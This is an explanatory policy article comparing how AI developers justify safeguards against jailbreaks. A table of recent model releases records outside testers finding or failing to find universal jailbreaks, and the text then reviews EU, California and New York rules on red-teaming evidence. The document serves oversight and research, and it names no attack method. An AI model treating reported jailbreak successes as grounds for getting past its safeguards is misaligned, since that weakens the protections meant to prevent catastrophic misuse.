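| Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, May 2025 | Attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe | People with basic technical training | Bounty figures, probably for these safeguards, published in January 2026 | US and UK institutes found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's safeguards | Replace the model with a weaker one if neither the required safeguards nor interim measures control the risk |
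| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Risks comparable to those of existing models | Malicious users, mainly in cyber and biology | Thousands of hours | Government and private testers found no universal jailbreak before launch | The Commerce Department can reimpose controls |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Novices and experts in biology; criminals, terrorists and mid-tier states in cyber | Over 700,000 hours of computing, and more than a month of private testing | The UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | Not stated with the claim |
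| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The same wording, for a Critical model | Mainly cyber attackers | Total hours not published | Four private organisations found no qualifying jailbreak | The 2025 framework halts development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| xAI's framework, August 2025 | The model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted queries | Malicious users seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks | None given with the threshold | FAR.AI later found hundreds of universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 | Temporary shutdown if running the system would materially and unjustifiably make a catastrophe more likely |

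Only xAI sets a numerical threshold, and it is probably the least useful of the five. A better one would combine a number with a description of the attacker, for example by requiring that no team of three experts with ordinary accounts and $30,000 can find a universal jailbreak within 200 hours. Such a threshold would still be somewhat arbitrary, but testers could show that a developer had failed to meet it.

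### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to setting criteria for this kind of evidence. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to:

- define in advance, in measurable terms, the levels of risk that they will and won't accept;
- make their safeguards robust enough under adversarial pressure, with jailbreaking as one of the examples;
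- use qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find any;
- give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable;
- restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or add further safeguards, if the risk becomes unacceptable.

The code lets each developer decide how robust its safeguards must be, so it wouldn't settle whether six hours of expert work is enough. But it requires developers to commit to a measurable standard before they see the results. On the public evidence alone, "sufficiently minimize" probably wouldn't meet that requirement, although OpenAI may have given the AI Office a more precise definition. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

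California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, decide whether their safeguards are adequate, and use third parties to assess them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

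A developer could comply with California's law by honestly describing a weak standard. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It also lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, justify removing it, and keep the full version for five years. OpenAI's public summary of its Safeguards Report gives one general reason for leaving details out. If it gave a reason for each omission, readers could tell which details might help an attacker and which, such as a pass mark, would mainly help outsiders check the decision.

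New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state's law sets a maximum attack success rate, a minimum number of red-teaming hours, or a level of jailbreak severity at which a developer must withdraw a model.
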